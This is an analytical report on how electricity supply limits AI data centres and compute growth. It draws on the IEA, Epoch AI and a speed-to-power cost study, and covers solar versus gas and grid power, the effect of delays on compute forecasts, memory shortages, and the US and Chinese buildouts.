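Expensive power may still be a good deal if it arrives early. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, tested this by modelling a training site with 100,000 GPUs and a peak load of about 131 MW at more than 4,300 locations in the continental United States. They counted the computing lost while waiting for power as part of each power source's cost, valuing it at $2.40 per GPU-hour, the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip.

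At that price, 100,000 GPUs bring in about $2.1 billion a year. Solar power with batteries in West Texas would cost 27 cents per kWh in their model. Using it instead of grid power at 6 cents would add a little under $200 million a year to the site's electricity bill. The revenue from starting one year earlier would therefore cover more than ten years of the extra cost.

But this argument favours solar power more than gas. Newkirk and colleagues assumed that a developer could build solar panels and batteries in two years, while a gas plant would take about four and a grid connection two and a half to five. On these assumptions, solar power with batteries was the cheapest option in 85% of locations, provided that the site used direct current throughout to avoid conversion losses. The grid was cheapest in nearly all the others. Gas became competitive only if the plant was running within three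 years, in which case it was cheapest in about 35% of locations.

Solar power does so well partly because the study requires full power in only 99% of hours, which allows for about 88 hours of shortage a year rather than five minutes. Newkirk and colleagues found that the extra computing time would not justify the cost of reaching 99.9%. The 99% standard is reasonable for training, which can pause and resume, but much less so for a service with customers waiting. It also strengthens the case for flexible grid connections, because a company that can accept 88 hours of shortage a year off the grid could accept similar cuts on it. The IEA's 70 GW calculation uses the same number of hours.

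Some of the study's assumptions favour solar power. Its grid waits are based on queues of power plants, and waits for data centres may differ. The model includes no delay for acquiring land, although solar farms of this size need hundreds or thousands of acres. Some of the direct-current equipment is also not yet available at scale. But the study leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

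The cost of waiting is also debatable. The $2.40 is revenue, and a developer that buys its chips only when the power is ready can postpone paying for them, so it loses less than that from a delay. At the median location, solar power loses its advantage over the grid if a GPU-hour is worth less than $1.61, and subtracting the cost of the chips and the building could bring the value close to that.

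The value of speed explains why companies keep ordering gas turbines at high prices. A company that pays enough may get its turbines sooner, but another buyer must then wait longer, because total supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers expand their factories.

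## What power delays mean for forecasts of AI compute

Forecasts of AI progress often start from compute, the amount of calculation available for training and running AI models. A shortage of power limits compute less than it limits construction, because each new generation of chips does more calculations per watt. A forecaster who uses the IEA's projections to estimate compute must multiply the power that AI data centres use by the calculations they do per watt.

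### From power to compute

In the IEA's Base Case, data centres that specialise in AI more than triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25% a year. Leading AI chips have gained 30% to 40% a year in performance per watt over the past decade, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. Together, these rates imply that total AI compute grows by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 1.75 a year, or 11 to 16 over five years, with better chips contributing more of the growth than extra power.

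The calculation is rough because operators keep old chips for years, so the average chip is less efficient than the newest, and the IEA notes that efficiency gains are gradually slowing. OpenAI's figures offer a partial check. Its data centres had 0.6 GW of capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that they held the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. Compute per gigawatt therefore rose by about a third, within the IEA's range. The check isn't fully independent, though, because Epoch AI worked out the chip numbers from power capacity and manufacturers' specifications.

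Compute has recently grown much faster than the Base Case implies. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. If chips become 35% more efficient each year, tripling compute takes about 2.2 times as much power. At that pace, AI data centres' power use would triple in under a year and a half, instead of the five years in the Base Case. The IEA's satellite tracking also shows that the capacity of cutting-edge AI sites more than tripled in 18 months. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by only 50% in 2025, but chips switched on in December add little to the year's total, and some of the chips Epoch AI counted were not yet running.

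The Base Case therefore assumes a sharp slowdown, with annual shipments of accelerators growing by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. For computing power to keep growing that fast with Base Case shipments, the average accelerator shipped would have to become more than twice as powerful every year.

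The IEA's April Base Case projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 raised this slightly, to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The difference equals a constant load of less than 6 GW.

### Why the largest training runs can grow faster

The compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI gives a range of four to six). The rate since early 2025 is less certain because data on recent closed models are limited. Even fourfold growth is more than double what the IEA's figures imply for total compute.

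Compute per training run can grow faster than the world's total AI compute for a while if developers train for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips. Training time has grown about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI expects it to stop growing at about nine months around 2027, because longer runs would not make economic sense.

Reaching that limit would make power needs grow faster. If each year training compute grows fivefold, runs get 1.4 times as long and efficiency improves by 35%, the largest run needs about 2.6 times as much power as the year before. If runs stopped getting longer, it would need 3.7 times as much each year. Developers have to find that power at one site, or at several that work together, so grid planners need forecasts for single runs as well as for the whole industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the US electricity industry's research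 institute, includes a forecast for single runs that Epoch AI prepared.

The leading companies still have room to increase their share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with 20%, and each year their compute quadruples while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

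If total AI compute grew only 1.6 to 1.75 times a year, as the IEA's figures imply, two companies that together had a fifth of it and quadrupled their own compute annually would need all of it much sooner, within about two years. After that, they could grow no faster than the total.

Until then, a power shortage might barely slow the leading AI companies, because they can outbid other users for the data centres that open. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Smaller companies and universities would feel the shortage first, through higher prices. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI thought the most likely cause was demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

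### What a two-year delay would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that developers plan to open 20 GW of AI data centres a year for five years, and that one-fifth of each year's capacity opens two years late.

| End of year | Planned total (GW) | Total with delays (GW) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 20% |
| 2 | 40 | 32 | 20% |
| 3 | 60 | 52 | 13% |
| 4 | 80 | 72 | 10% |
| 5 | 100 | 92 | 8% |

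The shortfall stops growing after the second year because late sites from earlier years begin to open. At the end, only the late sites from the last two years are missing, 4 GW from each. The length of the delay matters as much as the share of sites affected. A one-year delay would leave 96 GW at the end, and a delay of five years or more would leave 80 GW. The IEA's 20% estimate doesn't specify how long the delays last, so we can't calculate from it alone how much capacity will be missing in 2030.

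The loss of compute depends on when developers buy their chips. This example assumes that performance per watt improves by 35% a year. If the chips for late sites sit in storage, total compute at the end is about 12% lower than planned, because the missing sites would have held the newest chips. If developers instead buy current chips when the power arrives, the late sites open with better chips than planned, and the loss is about 5%. Compute grows by half in the final year, so these losses equal a delay of one to four months.

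A single company can lose much more. If its largest campus is among the late sites, it could go the full two years without enough capacity for its next big training run, unless it can rent some from someone else.

The Base Case probably already includes some of these delays, because bottlenecks were one reason the IEA kept it almost unchanged in April 2026 despite booming investment. Subtracting a fifth of new capacity from the Base Case would therefore count some delays twice.

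It is hard to tell how many power delays the IEA's forecast already includes, because its model starts from forecasts of server shipments. If a developer orders fewer servers because it expects to wait for power, the forecast can reflect the delay. If the servers arrive on time and then sit in a warehouse, the model may count electricity that nobody is using yet. The 8% shortfall in the example is therefore better used to test how sensitive a compute forecast is to power delays than to correct the IEA's numbers.

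### Chips and memory as the tighter limit

A data centre needs chips, memory, power, a building and money, and whichever is scarcest limits how much capacity developers can run. If they can get power for 30 GW of AI servers in a year but memory for only 25 GW, they can run 25 GW, and faster grid connections would not raise that total.

Memory may well be the scarcest input through 2027, with enough supply for only about 25 GW of AI servers a year. The leading systems from Nvidia and its rivals had less than 150 gigabytes of memory each in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. High-bandwidth memory also uses three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as conventional memory. Memory stocks fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' supply a year later.

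The scarcest input can change quickly. In 2025, chip packaging, the last stage of production, also limited supply, and by the end of the year memory did too. War in the Middle East has since damaged gas facilities in Qatar, which supplied about a third of the world's helium. Chip factories have no substitute for helium in cooling their most advanced equipment.

These shortages should end sooner than the shortage of grid capacity, because a new chip factory takes about two years to start production, at most half the time it takes to build a new transmission line in an advanced economy. If memory makers finish their new factories on time, power could become the tighter limit from 2028, when sites that depend on lines started in 2026 will still be without them.

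Spare electricity does little to help a country that lacks chips, as China shows. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people treated energy as "a given" (Fortune, 2025). Yet Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 estimate by Epoch AI.

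Horinger also uses electricity less efficiently. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips on 170 MW of power for computing equipment. That is about half as much compute per megawatt as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, even though the Horinger figure leaves out power for cooling. More power could make up for inefficient chips if Huawei could make enough of them, but it is also short of memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

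### Whether power will hold back the United States

The United States has better access to chips, so power is more likely to be its main limit. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on the country's computing capacity. But this is the premise of its analysis, so the claim needs support from elsewhere.

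NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grid, expects summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW in ten years, driven by new AI data centres (Fortune, 2026). That is 69% more growth than it projected a year earlier. US utilities have little recent experience of building this fast, because demand grew slowly for about 25 years. In Texas, ERCOT has forecast that it will not have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress. Such forecasts depend heavily on how many of the projects waiting to connect the operator expects to go ahead.

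Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that the US has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them. This fits the IEA's finding that existing US power plants could serve many more data centres if the centres used less grid power at peak times. The delivery problem also means that building more power plants where their electricity can't easily reach data centres would do little for AI.

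The main evidence against a severe power limit is that very large sites keep opening. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, according to Epoch AI, and Meta's Hyperion site should have more than twice the computing capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028. OpenAI roughly tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, growth in training compute and data centre size appears set to continue through 2030.

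These successes come from some of the world's richest developers, which can pay for on-site gas or choose among many locations. They show that a company with enough money can still get a gigawatt, but we can learn little from them about the projects that never found power. They also date from when the industry was smaller. At OpenAI's rate of growth, a company with 2 GW needs another 4 GW in the next year and 12 GW the year after, so a grid that could supply the earlier additions might be unable to supply the later ones.

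Limits on funding could stop that growth before limits on grid capacity do. Once the leading companies use most of the world's AI compute, continuing to quadruple it would require total investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI argues that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. If investment levels off first, demand for new connections will grow more slowly, and grid capacity will have time to catch up with it.

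### More capability from the same power

Even an accurate forecast of compute would not be enough to predict what AI can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. The compute needed for a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months, according to research cited by the IEA. At that rate, about six weeks of progress would make up for the 12% loss of compute in the delay example. The industry would still be behind where it would have been with the same software and no delays.

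Industry reports cited by the IEA indicate that the cost per token (a word or part of a word) of running a finished model has fallen by orders of magnitude over the past several years. Newer hardware, better models and better software all contributed, so electricity use per task need not fall at the same rate. Google reported a 33-fold drop in the energy used per text prompt in the year to May 2025, though this figure covers only one company and one kind of use.

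Hardware can also improve in ways that a count of calculations doesn't measure. Running AI agents depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year while its compute grew by a factor of 2.6, so a forecast based on compute alone would have underestimated the growth in that capacity.

These savings mostly make existing abilities cheaper. A developer seeking the best possible model will usually use them for a larger training run, and users ask for more when prices fall. Generating a video or running an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a short text answer. The IEA's projections already include large efficiency gains and still show electricity use doubling by 2030.

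A shortage of power would therefore affect some uses of AI more than others. Ten billion simple text queries a day, about the number of internet searches worldwide, would use less than 4 TWh a year even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each. That is under 1% of what data centres use now, so late grid connections would hardly threaten this use. These delays would do more to limit the largest training runs and the number of agents that companies can run at once.
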